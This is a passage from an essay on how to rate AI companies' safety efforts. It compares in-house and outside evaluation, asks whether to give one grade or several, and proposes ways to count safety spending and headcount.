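Spending is a poor measure of skill. METR probably spent very little on asking the question about Anthropic's training that led the company to correct its claim about the chain of thought. Judged by spending, a wasteful company would look more committed than an efficient one. This problem will grow as AI agents make testing cheaper, and it is the main reason not to treat a developer's own effort as a safety score. But spending still matters when a company claims to take safety seriously, because it shows what the company was willing to give up.

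Some people would give in-house work more weight because they think it is better. *Independent evaluations*, part of a report by the US Commerce Department's NTIA, described internal evaluations as "more mature and robust" than independent ones at the time. It also concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be enough, because companies may be more forgiving of themselves. Both points support reporting developers' own effort and outside scrutiny separately, so that readers can focus on whichever they trust more without having to accept someone else's weights.

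NTIA also warned that pressure to open up to outsiders may discourage companies from examining themselves rigorously. A public record of responses could have this effect. If every serious in-house finding becomes a public entry that the company must answer, managers may prefer that staff look less hard or describe problems more mildly. Publishing outside findings individually but in-house findings only as totals would reduce this risk, and an embedded evaluator could check the totals.

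A single grade is also practical, because journalists, investors and job applicants will remember that a company got a C+, but few will study three results and a page of notes. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. But three grades would still be easy to remember, and a company could see more clearly what to improve. Under the present system, Anthropic could try to raise its C+ by hiring more in-house testers, even though the panel's complaint was about outside evaluation.

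The most serious objection is that nobody can fill in the account. The largest Western developers did not even give the Future of Life Institute headcounts for their safety teams, and Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. Companies that did publish H could inflate it, because many safety evaluations also have commercial uses. A hacking test, for example, helps a company assess how dangerous a model is, but also helps it sell the model to security firms.

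A common definition would limit this. For example, a company could count the full cost of a test only if its safety framework requires the test, and half the cost of tests that its product teams would have run anyway. The half weight is arbitrary, but it would be the same for every company, and an outside accountant could check it without seeing model secrets. Until companies publish such figures, anyone comparing them should give ranges for H and S and leave a company unranked if its range overlaps with a competitor's.
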